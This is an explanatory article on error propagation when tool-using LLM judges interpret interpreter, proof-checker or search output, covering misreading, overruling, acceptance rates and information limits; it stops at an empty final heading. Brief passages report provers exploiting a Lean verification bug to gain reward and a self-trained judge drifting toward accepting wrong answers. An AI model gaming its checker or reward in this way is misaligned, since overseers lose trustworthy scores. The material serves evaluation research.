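# Error propagation when a learned judge interprets tool output

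## How a judge turns a tool's result into a score

A learned judge is a trained language model that scores or ranks answers, most often those of other language models. Developers use judges to compare finished systems and to supply the reward signal during training. Some judges can call a tool (an outside program such as a Python interpreter, a calculator, a proof checker or a search engine) before they score. Even if the tool always returns the correct result, the judge can make a mistake when it decides what to run, works out what the result means for the answer, or produces the score.

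### Reward models, generative judges and their tools

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots: people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns from their choices, and the chatbot then trains to raise the reward model's number. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, give the usual training loss as

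$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer people preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the model's number and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Only the gap between the two numbers matters, and the formula contains no explicit requirement such as a minimum length. If people tended to prefer poems that were long enough, the model may pick up length, or it may pick up something that merely goes along with length.

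A generative judge writes out its reasoning about an answer before giving a verdict. *J1* (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) is a framework that uses reinforcement learning to train judges to do this. The verdict may be a score for a single answer (pointwise), a choice between two (pairwise) or a choice among several (listwise). *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the ordinary case as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing under evaluation (not the prompt, as above), $C$ is any accompanying context, such as a list of criteria, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Such a judge can use only $x$, $C$ and what is stored in its weights.

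A judge without tools often has too little to go on. Language models miscalculate, miscount, cannot run the code they read, and lack facts that are recent or obscure. Li and colleagues point out that human graders use a calculator or a search engine in the same situations. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which the task was to write a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. A judge without tools compared two attempts line by line and counted 23 Os in the first and 20 in the second. It then wrote that the second had more, and chose it. A short Python program counted 58 and 60, and also found that the second attempt was not all in capitals. The program corrects the miscount, but the judge also treated 20 as more than 23, and a judge with a tool still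 has to compare the numbers itself.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs. For example, a judge can only find out whether a program left the right files on a disk, or whether a web page still supports a claim, by checking the disk or the page. Code execution and search were the most common tools in a sample of 34 tool-using judges that You et al. labeled by hand.

### Six steps from answer to score

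Xu and colleagues call their judge TIR-Judge, after "tool-integrated reasoning", and its only tool is a Python interpreter. In the example they use to introduce it, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words about the beauty of eucalyptus trees and their many uses. A text-only judge writes that the resulting poem has 392 words and meets the requirement. The judge with the interpreter writes one line of code to count the words, the interpreter prints 321, and the judge concludes that the poem is too short.

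The second judge's work falls into six steps, and the interpreter performs one of them. The slips in the last column are hypothetical.

| Step | Performed by | In the poem example | One way it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a requirement to test | Learned model | The judge picks length for testing and settles form and topic by reading | The judge never tests the length, because the poem looks long |
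| Write the call | Learned model | The judge writes a program that splits the poem at spaces and counts the pieces | The judge leaves out a stanza when it copies the poem into the program |
| Run the call | Tool | The interpreter prints 321 | The interpreter runs out of time and returns no number |
| Read the output | Learned model | The judge takes 321 as the word count and compares it with 350 | The judge treats "at least 350" as "roughly 350" |
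| Weigh it against everything else | Learned model | The judge sets a failed length against a correct form and topic | The judge sticks to its first impression that the poem is long enough |
| Emit the score | Learned model | The judge writes that the poem does not fully follow the prompt | The judge's text calls the poem too short, but its score is a 9 |

Xu and colleagues have a compact notation for this. A trajectory is the running record of one judgment, in which a piece of reasoning $r$, a piece of code $c$ and an output $o$ alternate:

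$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

$J$ is the judge, $I$ the interpreter, $x$ the user's prompt (the judge also has the answers in front of it), $s_k$ the trajectory after round $k$, and $\oplus$ means "append this text". When the judge stops calling the tool, after round $T$, it produces its verdict:

$$a \sim J(x \oplus s_T)$$

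The sign $\sim$ means that the left side is a random draw from the model's output distribution. The model samples the reasoning, the code and the verdict, while the interpreter computes the output from the code alone. The poem example has one round, with $o_1 = 321$. The interpreter never receives the number 350 or the user's prompt, so it cannot return "too short". The model compares 321 with 350 in the next piece of reasoning or in $a$, in the same stream of text as the verdict, and the notation has no separate symbol for this comparison.

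The last formula doesn't force $a$ to agree with $o_1$ either. The 321 is a few characters in a long context that also contains the poem, the instructions and the judge's earlier remarks, and two draws from the same trajectory could in principle end in different verdicts. In an earlier version of their survey, You and colleagues describe results from checking tools as "interpreted by the agent in context", which fairly describes what the notation allows.

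### What happens on either side of the tool

In this call, the interpreter counted the words in the judge's copy of the poem. TIR-Judge's program begins by assigning the poem's text to a variable, so the judge has to reproduce that text token by token in the code. Under its instructions, each program is independent of the others, so a second call needs a second copy. If the judge drops a line while copying, the interpreter correctly counts the words in an incomplete poem.

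The call also determines what counts as a word. Splitting at spaces counts a hyphenated compound as one word, and it also counts a dash with a space on each side as a word. If the minimum is 350 words, this could change the verdict on a poem of 348 words but hardly matters for one of 321.

Some bad tool calls produce an error message, but others, such as one with a dropped stanza, do not. The line of code in Xu and colleagues' illustration lacks its last closing parenthesis, presumably because of a slip in preparing the figure, so a real interpreter would return a syntax error instead of the 321 shown. When a call produces an error, TIR-Judge receives only the last line of the message, which keeps the context short, and can then try again.

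TIR-Judge also learns when to call the tool, since its prompt tells it only that it "may use Python code". A trajectory gets the full reward of 1 if the verdict matches the reference label, the output has the prescribed format, and the judge makes at most three calls, all of which run without error. A correct verdict that breaks one of the other conditions gets 0.1, and a wrong verdict gets 0. On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the format condition also requires the judge to make no calls. None of these conditions compares the verdict with the tool output, so a judge that misread 321 but still chose the right label would get the full reward if it met the other conditions. Training therefore discourages misreading only to the extent that it leads to wrong verdicts.

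Weighing is the vaguest step. For pointwise scoring, TIR-Judge's instructions set a scale from 1 to 10 and describe the two ends: 10 for an answer that follows the instruction fully and is correct, 1 for one that is irrelevant or evasive or misses key aspects. They don't specify a score for a lovely poem on the right subject that is 29 words too short. A 3 and a 7 are both defensible, and the interpreter doesn't help the judge choose between them.

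Judges also differ in how they output the score. TIR-Judge writes it as text between two tags. Themis, the tool-using reward model of Li and colleagues, works through stages labeled thought, action, observation, rationale and reward. It writes the rationale as ordinary text, but the reward comes from a separate feed-forward layer, which turns the model's internal state into a number. Only training keeps the two consistent, so Themis could find fault with an answer in the rationale and still give it a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a third method, in which the judge must answer "Yes" or "No" and the reward comes from its logits for those two words, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word. That judge reads Python solutions to school mathematics problems without running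 them, so it has no tool output to interpret.

### Verifiers that score by ordinary code

A developer can check a requirement like the poem's without a learned judge. A person chooses the requirement and writes a programmed verifier once, in advance. The verifier takes the poem directly from the system that produced it, so nobody retypes it. It then splits the poem at spaces, counts the pieces, and returns 1 if there are at least 350 and 0 otherwise. This last comparison is a fixed scoring rule, ordinary code that turns a tool output into a score without a learned model, so a count of 321 gives 0 however well the poem reads.

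Although TIR-Judge is meant to go beyond verifiers of this kind, Xu and colleagues used them to label part of its training data. They took prompts whose requirements a program can check, collected answers from several models, and used the program to sort the answers into better and worse.

Scoring has to go beyond programmed checks because most requirements can't be checked that way. No one has a reliable ten-line program that tests whether a poem conveys the beauty of a tree. Rule-based scoring presupposes "tasks with formalizable targets", as You and colleagues put it. A programmed verifier can also be wrong. If it counts free-standing dashes as words, it will accept some poems that are too short. But it will accept the same ones on every run, which makes the fault easier to find than one that varies with sampling.

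*Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes one arrangement in between, in which language models write programmatic judges from a prompt containing example comparisons and their correct verdicts. The program then computes the verdict, and no model reads its output afterwards. In You and colleagues' general scheme, the judge gathers results into a state $s_T$, and a function $g$ turns that state into the verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. This function is the language model in TIR-Judge and a line of code in a programmed verifier.

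### Acceptance rates

Comparing judges and verifiers requires measuring how often each is wrong and in which direction. A yes-or-no requirement has four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer meets the requirement** | True acceptance | False rejection |
| **Answer fails the requirement** | False acceptance | True rejection |

The true acceptance rate is the share the judge accepts among answers that meet the requirement, so it uses only the upper row. The false acceptance rate is the share the judge accepts among answers that fail the requirement, so it uses only the lower row. The text-only judge's "392" led to a false acceptance, and the interpreter's 321 led to a true rejection. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 needs a cut-off score for acceptance before either rate can be calculated. Raising the cut-off can lower both rates but never raise them.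 A pairwise judge chooses between two answers instead of accepting or rejecting each one, and researchers usually report how often it picks the right answer.

Both rates are measured against the requirement itself, not the tool output. A judge whose verdicts always followed from its word counts would still have false acceptances if some of the counts came from a faulty call. The same two rates can describe a tool on its own if its output is a plain pass or fail.

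The share of accepted answers that are good depends on the judge's two rates and on how many of the answers it receives are good. For example, a hypothetical judge might have a true acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 15%. If 120 out of 200 poems are long enough, it accepts 108 of those and 12 of the 80 short ones, so 10% of the accepted poems are too short. If only 20 are long enough, it accepts 18 of those and 27 of the 180 short ones, so 60% of the accepted poems are too short.

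## When a score inherits a tool's exactness

Xu and colleagues gave their judge an interpreter because, they write, tools "enable exact validation of reasoning steps". It is tempting to conclude that the judge's verdict is then exact as well. Written out, that argument has four premises:

1. The tool returns the correct result for the call it receives.
2. The call tests the requirement.
3. The judge reads the output correctly.
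4. The output as read fixes the score: the judge accepts the answer if the output shows that it meets the requirement, and rejects it otherwise.

If all four premises hold for an answer, the verdict on that answer is right. The verdict can also be right when some of them fail, since a judge that runs the wrong program and then misreads the result will sometimes reach the right verdict by chance. Exactness, meaning that a tool always returns the correct result for its call, guarantees only premise 1. The other three depend on what the judge does.

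### Three failures with a perfect tool

Premise 2 nearly fails in Xu and colleagues' example of the letter to a friend. The user asked for "the letter o" at least 40 times, but the judge's program counted only capital Os. This did no harm because any small o would break the all-capitals rule anyway. Without that rule, a letter with 30 capital Os and 15 small ones would meet the requirement, but the judge would reject it after the interpreter correctly counted 30 capital Os.

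For premise 3, suppose the judge writes a program that prints whether a poem is *too short* (under 350 words). For a poem of 321 words, it prints "True". If the judge takes "True" to mean "passed", it wrongly accepts the poem, even though the program tested the right thing and its output was correct.

Premise 4 fails if the judge receives two poems of 321 words each, notes that both are too short, and gives the dull one a 3 and the moving one an 8. With a cut-off of 6, it rejects the dull poem and accepts the moving one. The tool's output was the same for both, so the difference in scores came from something else. A human reader might well agree with the 8, since length was only one of the things the user asked for. Someone who wants a score for overall quality doesn't want premise 4 to hold, but then the score isn't an exact verdict on length.

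### Correct results for the wrong call

Premises 1 and 2 are harder to separate than they look. In Python, `int(0.29*100)` returns 28. Computers store most decimal numbers as binary approximations, as the Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains, and the approximation to 0.29 is slightly too low. Multiplying it by 100 gives 28.999999999999996, and `int` drops everything after the decimal point. Python's manual used to say that this conversion "may round or truncate as in C", until *Fix outdated note about 'int' rounding or truncating* changed it to say that the conversion truncates. The same problem occurs in Perl, where `int(-6.725/0.025)` produces −268 instead of −269, an example given in its manual, Perldoc.

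Suppose a user asks how many cents there are in $0.29, and the judge checks the correct answer, 29, with `int(0.29*100)`. Python returns 28, so the judge rejects the answer. That result is correct under Python's rules but wrong in arithmetic. One could blame premise 1 and say that Python isn't an exact calculator, or blame premise 2 and say that the judge wrote the wrong program. Blaming premise 2 is more useful because it ties "correct" to the rules of the language, which a reader can look up, and because it points to the repair, `round(0.29*100)`, which returns 29. Python's module for exact fractions also gives 29 if the program enters 0.29 as text. If the program enters it as an ordinary number, the module starts from the stored approximation and keeps the error.

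Rounding errors are usually tiny, and rounding the final result is enough for most uses. They matter when a program truncates, tests two numbers for equality (`0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 == 0.3` evaluates to False) or adds large numbers that nearly cancel. In an example of such cancellation from the Python documentation, six numbers have an exact sum of about 0.0000000000008, but adding them one at a time in a loop gives about −0.005. If a judge's verdict depended on whether the total was positive, it would change with the method of addition, even though the interpreter would run the code correctly either way.

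The same difficulty arises with proof checkers, which are about as exact as tools get. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check, and its kernel is the small core program that does the checking. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. The kernel establishes only that a proof proves the *formal* statement, not that this statement matches the original problem in English. Most of the defects in the collections enter in that translation, though people often treat the collections as self-verifying because every solution comes with a machine-checked proof.

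Some translation errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero, so 2/0 = 0. These conventions are legitimate, but a translator who forgets them changes the problem. Other errors come from leaving something out. An AI system called Aristotle resolved Problem 124, an open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. In a problem from another collection, the hypotheses contradicted one another, so any conclusion followed from them.

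Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of the collections, about 10,300 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. This count isn't an error rate, because the versions overlap and many findings are only warnings, for instance that a formula might divide by zero. The evidence is much stronger for 398 of the findings, which have a machine-checkable certificate that something is wrong with the statement.

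Misstatements cause errors in both directions. Weakened statements are easier to prove, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a repaired version of one collection. Other flawed statements are false, so no one can prove them. Two theorem-proving models solved none of 20 such statements. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

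A judge that uses Lean to check an answer must first translate the answer's claim into Lean, and that translation depends on the judge's own judgment. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using a second language model to check translations on 92 already labeled problems. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Such a check could help decide what a human should review, but it would be a poor way to guarantee premise 2.

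Premise 1 can also be false. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one command report success even though the kernel had never checked the proof. At least three claimed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two premises. The researchers planted errors in proofs about models of games, then ran two checking procedures, one written in Python and the other based on Lean with an additional audit of the statements.

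| Planted error | Python checker | Lean and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof certificate | 12 of 12 caught | 12 of 12 caught |
| Python and Lean versions of the model disagree | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Theorem true only because its premises can't be met or no starting state exists | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6, all by the audit |
| Wrong rule in the model of the game | None | None |
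| Theorem about the wrong goal or model version | None | None |

The counts are small, but both procedures caught every error of the kind premise 1 is about, and neither caught a wrong rule or a wrong goal. To catch those, someone has to compare the model with the actual game, or the theorem with the question it was meant to answer.

Software tests make the gap easy to measure, because one can write better tests and count how many programs stop passing. SWE-Bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks, each scored by running a project's own tests on a proposed fix, called a patch. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading systems, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

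One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how the program passes a password to a database tool. The tool requires text, so a correct patch has to convert the password. But the original test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) has a similar case from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task was to handle missing values when fitting a curve to two lists of numbers. The test covered only rows in which both values were missing, and a wrong patch passed.

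The 19.78% figure depends on the new tests being correct. A language model wrote them, and some may reject patches that solve the task in an unusual way. Yu and colleagues loosened tests that were too closely tied to the reference solution, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A judge that writes its own tests is more exposed to error than a benchmark that uses tests written by a project's developers. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for tests like the judge's, with 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches. Lu and colleagues point out that a set of tests can accept an incorrect patch or reject a correct one even if it passes a natural validation check, which is to fail on the faulty program and pass on the reference patch. Their benchmark therefore measures how well tests reproduce the fault, accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones.

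Premise 1 hardly holds for a search engine. The results are always correct in the narrow sense that they are the pages the engine's ranking puts first. But the ranking doesn't guarantee that those pages are true or relevant to the question, so a judge has no exactness to inherit. In Li and colleagues' tests, Themis picked the better of two answers every time on questions that called for a calendar or a weather service. On questions that called for Google search, it did so 76% of the time when trained on that tool alone and 65% when trained on all its tools together. The questions differed as well as the tools, so the search results can't account for the whole gap.

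### Which properties reach the score

Exactness is only one of the properties that make tools attractive, and the others don't all depend on the same premises.

A tool is deterministic if the same call always produces the same output. This does little to make the score repeatable, because the judge may run a different program on the same poem or reach a different verdict each time. A developer can remove this randomness by making the judge always choose the most probable next token, but the judge will then repeat its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

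Removing randomness from only the last step can also discard information. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that a judge assigns a probability to every possible score, but the usual practice is to keep only the most probable one. For example, a judge might give one poem a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another poem a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 1. Both poems get a 4. *TrustJudge* proposes using the average weighted by probability instead, which gives 4.4 and 2.8. This average is just as repeatable, and it takes into account the 40% chance of a 1 for the second poem.

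A checker is sound if it never accepts anything that fails its specification. It may still reject things that meet the specification, so its only errors are false rejections. Apart from bugs, Lean's kernel is sound because it accepts no invalid proof. It rejects a flawed proof even when the theorem is true, so a rejection doesn't mean that the theorem is false.

The score keeps the checker's soundness only if the judge never accepts an answer that the checker has rejected. A sound checker rejects every answer that fails the specification, so the judge's false acceptance rate is the share of these answers that it accepts anyway. If it accepts one in twenty, the rate is 5%, whereas the checker's was zero. Letting the judge reject answers that the checker has accepted will add false rejections but no false acceptances. These errors are defined relative to the specification, so if the theorem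 misstates the requirement, an answer can meet the specification and still fail the requirement, even when the judge never overrides the checker.

Yu and colleagues describe passing the tests in SWE-Bench as necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct. But tests can also reject correct patches, so a judge can't fully trust either a pass or a failure.

A tool is indifferent to wording and style if its output stays the same when an answer's tone or polish changes but the tested property doesn't. A word counter returns 321 for any 321-word poem, dull or moving. The judge also reads the poem, though, so style can still affect its score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a method for studying how such cues shift a judge's scores. The researchers had a language model insert plausible academic citations or scholarly terms into answers, and looked for a direction in the judge's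 internal activations along which the resulting bias concentrates. Style can affect the score after the tool's output arrives, and it can also affect whether the judge calls the tool, since a judge that finds an answer convincing may not test it. The score inherits the tool's indifference only if style has neither effect.

The last property is a record that others can rerun. The judge's code and the tool output are plain text, so anyone with the log can run the code again and compare the results. This property survives better than the others because it doesn't depend on the judge's reading or verdict. With TIR-Judge, a reader can also compare the poem copied into the code with the original to check for missing stanzas.

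The log has to include the tool's version, because Lean and its library change quickly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that a problem written for one version may fail to compile in a later one or change in meaning. A web search can return different pages when it is rerun the next day, so the log must keep the pages themselves. A successful rerun confirms only that the call produces the output, and someone still has to read the call to see whether it tested the requirement.

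| Property | Does it reach the score? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Only with help from the judge | The call tests the requirement, the judge reads the output correctly, and the output fixes the score |
| Determinism | Not by default | The developer removes the randomness from the judge's code, reading and verdict |
| Soundness | Lost as soon as the judge may accept after a rejection | The judge accepts only what the checker accepts, and the specification matches the requirement |
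| Indifference to wording and style | Rarely, since the judge reads the answer | Style affects neither the choice of call nor the score |
| A record that others can rerun | Survives beside the score, whatever the judge does with the output | The log holds the full call, the output and the tool's version, and the tool is deterministic |

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory sets a general limit on what a score can retain from a tool output. Let $M$ be 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, let $O$ be the tool output, and let $S$ be the score. The entropy $H(M)$ measures the uncertainty about $M$ in bits, and $H(M \mid O)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows $O$. The difference is the mutual information between the two:

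$$I(M;O) = H(M) - H(M \mid O)$$

If half of all poems are long enough, $H(M)$ is one bit, and a correct word count removes all of it.

Suppose that the score depends on the answer only through the tool output. Then $S$ tells someone who already knows $O$ nothing further about $M$. The data-processing inequality says that in this case

$$I(M;S) \le I(M;O)$$

In words, the score can't carry more information about correctness than the output does, whatever the judge does with the output. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof, which in these symbols runs

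$$I(M;O) = H(M) - H(M \mid O,S) \ge H(M) - H(M \mid S) = I(M;S)$$

The first step holds because $S$ adds nothing to $O$. The second holds because forgetting $O$ can't make anyone less uncertain.

The two sides are equal if the score keeps everything in the output that bears on $M$. Tulsiani's exercise uses a coin that has one of two known biases. To guess which, one needs the number of heads in a series of tosses but not their order. Similarly, reducing a word count to "at least 350, yes or no" loses nothing about the length requirement. But if a judge misreads the output and flips the verdict on a random tenth of the poems, $I(M;S)$ drops by nearly half, from one bit to about 0.53.

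*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses the same inequality as a standard for evaluation metrics. Rewriting an answer without access to new information about the task, for example by inserting filler, can't increase the information it shares with a reference answer, so on average a good metric shouldn't give the rewritten answer a higher score.

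The inequality limits information, which isn't the same as accuracy. A judge that always swaps "True" and "False" is wrong about every poem, but its verdicts preserve the full bit because anyone who knew about the swap could reverse them.

There is an obvious objection to applying any of this to a learned judge: the judge also sees the answer. Its score can depend on the answer directly, so the condition of the inequality fails and the limit doesn't bind it. Writing $Y$ for the answer and holding the prompt fixed, the limit that does apply is

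$$I(M;S) \le I(M;(Y,O)) = I(M;O) + I(M;Y \mid O)$$

The last term can be large even if the output on its own is worthless. Tulsiani illustrates this with three bits, any two of which are independent but together determine the third. The same structure can arise when a judge checks a yes-or-no calculation. Suppose that the tool computes the true result, that yes and no are equally common, and that the answer under evaluation is right half the time, independently of the true result. Neither the output nor the answer alone gives any information about whether the answer is right, but comparing them shows whether it is. A score based only on the output would therefore be useless, so either the judge or a program that contains both must compare them.

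The objection is correct, and it partly favors the judge, because the mathematics allows a judge to do better than its tool. The judge might notice that the program contains only part of the poem, or recognize 28 cents as a truncation error, and write a better tool call.

The wider limit is also nearly vacuous for tools that only compute. A poem's text determines its word count, so the prompt and the answer contain all the information about $M$ before the interpreter runs. The interpreter adds no information in this sense, but it performs a computation that language models do badly, and mutual information doesn't measure how hard a computation is. A search engine is different because it can bring in facts that are in neither the prompt nor the answer.

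But neither formula guarantees that the judge will use its access to the answer well. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives evidence that this access can do great harm, though its judges had no tools and were tested on school mathematics problems. Zhou trained a small model on its own verdicts, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of its answers that it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Telling the judge to recompute the solution barely helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under evaluation, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the answer under evaluation.

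A judge that solved each problem independently and accepted only exact matches would accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Zhou puts the upper limit on this rate at about 7%. From the gap between 7% and 71.9%, Zhou calculates that at least 1.2 bits of information leaked from the displayed answer into the judge's own solution, assuming the judge followed the instruction to solve first and compare afterwards. This is a single-author preprint about small models under conditions chosen to keep their accuracy low, and the gap was much smaller for models that could reason at length.

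If the result carries over to judges with tools, which Zhou didn't test, a judge should write its calculation from the question alone and look at the answer only to compare. A judge can do this when checking a price in cents, but not when checking the length of a poem, because the program needs the poem's text to count its words. In that case the judge, or preferably the developer, can still decide how to count before anyone reads the poem.

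## Tool output that the judge misreads

A judge misreads a tool output when it misinterprets what the output shows or what follows from it. For example, the interpreter might print a poem's word count, 321, and the judge might take it for the number of characters. A judge overrules the output when it interprets it correctly but gives a verdict that contradicts it, such as deciding that the 321-word poem is long enough despite recognizing that the user wanted at least 350 words. Clearer output, or a program that makes the comparison itself, can prevent a misreading, but neither will do much about a judge that interprets the result correctly and gives it little weight.

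### Telling misreading from overruling

Suppose the minimum length is 350 words and a judge writes, "The code counts 321 words, so the length is fine." The judge may have overlooked the minimum, compared the numbers incorrectly, or treated a 29-word shortfall as acceptable. The transcript is consistent with all three. A longer explanation from the judge might not settle the question, because it may not match what produced the verdict.

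In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to sort judges' failures into four categories, including misinterpreted tool output and incorrect reasoning from accurate evidence. Their judges check the work of AI agents by opening web pages, inspecting files and databases, or operating office software.

Shi and colleagues' example of misinterpreted output shows how hard the sorting is. An agent had to fix a bug in a neural network's code, where one layer took 256 inputs instead of 512, but it changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole file, analyzed the unrelated change at length and never checked the layer's dimensions. Nothing in this account shows that the judge was wrong about what the file contained. It read the faulty line but missed its importance, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a lack of domain knowledge.

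In one example of incorrect reasoning, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge read the tool output correctly, finding seven pairs of duplicates and confirming that one file from each pair was still in the old folder. It considered the strict interpretation of the task, under which both files had to move, but wrongly accepted the agent's more lenient one.

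In another case from Shi and colleagues, the judge searched for a file that the agent should have created, found that it didn't exist and wrote that the agent had failed to create it, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. They suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before giving its final verdict, or that the software picked up an earlier, incorrect one, so the judge may not have misread or overruled the search result.

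An experiment can separate misreading from overruling better than a transcript can. A researcher could stop the judge after the tool returns and ask it what the output shows. A wrong answer would suggest that the judge misread the output, while a right answer followed by a contrary verdict would suggest that the judge overruled it. The second inference is not conclusive, because the question itself may make the judge read more carefully than usual.

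### Common kinds of misreading

Structured output, often in JSON, a text format that nests labeled fields inside one another, gives a judge many chances to pick the wrong value. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, asked a model for the arrival airport of a particular flight. The tool output described a journey from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki. The flight ended in Helsinki, but the model gave the code for Stockholm, where the whole journey ended. In another case, a model found the right field in the wrong record and gave the floor area of a different type of hotel room. The hotel data also had three fields for a room's name, "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", with different values.

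A judge can also find the right number but mistake its unit or sign. If a timer reports milliseconds and prints 1400, a judge that assumes seconds will reject a program that meets a two-second limit. If a program prints a poem's word count minus the required minimum, −29 means the poem is 29 words too short, but a judge that overlooks the minus sign will think it has 29 words to spare. A judge may also compare numbers incorrectly. When Kate and colleagues asked models which hotel rooms cost less than $112.89, those that answered straight from the data failed to compare the prices correctly, a comparison that is trivial for a program.

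A judge can mistake a crash caused by its own code for a fault in the answer it is judging. For example, a judge might test a correct sorting function with a script that misspells the function's name. The interpreter returns an error, and the judge concludes that the function doesn't work. Judges trained to write code cause fewer of these crashes. Xu and colleagues report a syntax error rate of 1.20% for the version of TIR-Judge trained without examples from a stronger model, compared with 4.95% for the underlying model given only access to the interpreter.

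Judges can make a similar mistake with empty results. A judge that misspells a name when searching for a news report might get no hits and conclude that the event never happened. An empty result is evidence of absence only to the extent that the search would have found the thing if it existed. Looking for a file by its exact name in the right folder meets that condition well, but a web search often doesn't.

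In a long log, the judge may miss the line that matters, such as one failed test among 400 that passed. Kate and colleagues measured the effect of length using JSON outputs of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the output grew, by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large. They then moved the relevant record through eight positions in the longest output. Models tended to do better when the record was near the end, and accuracy varied with position by between 5% (GPT-4o) and 75% (Mistral Large).

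A judge that is given a screenshot has to recognize what it shows. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) reproduces a recording of someone designing a logo. The instruction specified a triangle, but a pentagon appears partway through. The recoloring and export then go as requested, so the finished file looks plausible. A judge can miss the error by mistaking the pentagon for a triangle or by checking only the colors.

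### Output lost before the judge reads it

Some information is lost before the judge reads the tool output. When its code fails, TIR-Judge receives only the last line of the Python error message, which gives the type of error and a short description, for example `IndexError: list index out of range`. The lines above it show where in the code the error occurred. Without them, the judge may be unable to determine whether the answer's code or the judge's own test caused the crash, and so may wrongly attribute the crash to the answer. The output seems to be cut only when a run fails, since the two-line output in Xu and colleagues' letter example reaches the judge whole.

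Other systems truncate tool output by length. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) had models check physics simulations and limited each tool result to 4,000 characters. The models could still examine numerical data beyond the limit by saving it and analyzing it with another program. A judge without that option may never learn what the missing part contained.

Images also lose detail. Lù and colleagues shrank every screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels for judges that received a whole recording at once. Some models couldn't take in that many images, so the researchers combined four consecutive screenshots into one. Small print, such as a folder path or the name of a chat channel, may be hard to read at that size.

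A summary written by a model can introduce errors as well as omit things. In Shi and colleagues' web searches, the model that acts as judge first summarizes each long page, then works from the summary. GPT-5 mini wrote its summaries at a low reasoning setting, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them with explicit reasoning turned off. If a summary leaves out a date or attaches it to the wrong country, the judge can read the summary correctly and still be wrong about the page. The judge is also less likely to notice the mistake because the same model performs both steps.

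In one of their transcripts, the task was to find films that opened on the same day in mainland China and the United States. The answer cited a web page as evidence for the American release date of *The Beekeeper*, but the judge opened the page and wrote that it confirmed the Chinese date. The answer may have mislabeled the page, the summary of the page may have left out the country, or the judge may have mixed up the two countries. The printed transcript includes neither the page nor the summary, so the cause is unclear. The discrepancy didn't affect the verdict, because the judge found both dates on another page.

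Kate and colleagues left summarization out of their main experiments because in early trials it lost information, particularly relationships expressed by the data's structure. They did test shortening JSON mechanically by keeping one entry from each list. This can be enough for a model that only needs to see how the data is arranged before writing a program to search it. Models wrote the most accurate programs when they saw the full output, and did better with the shortened version than with none. A model that has to answer directly from the text can't rely on the shortened version, because the entry it needs may have been removed.

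### Reading data directly or through a program

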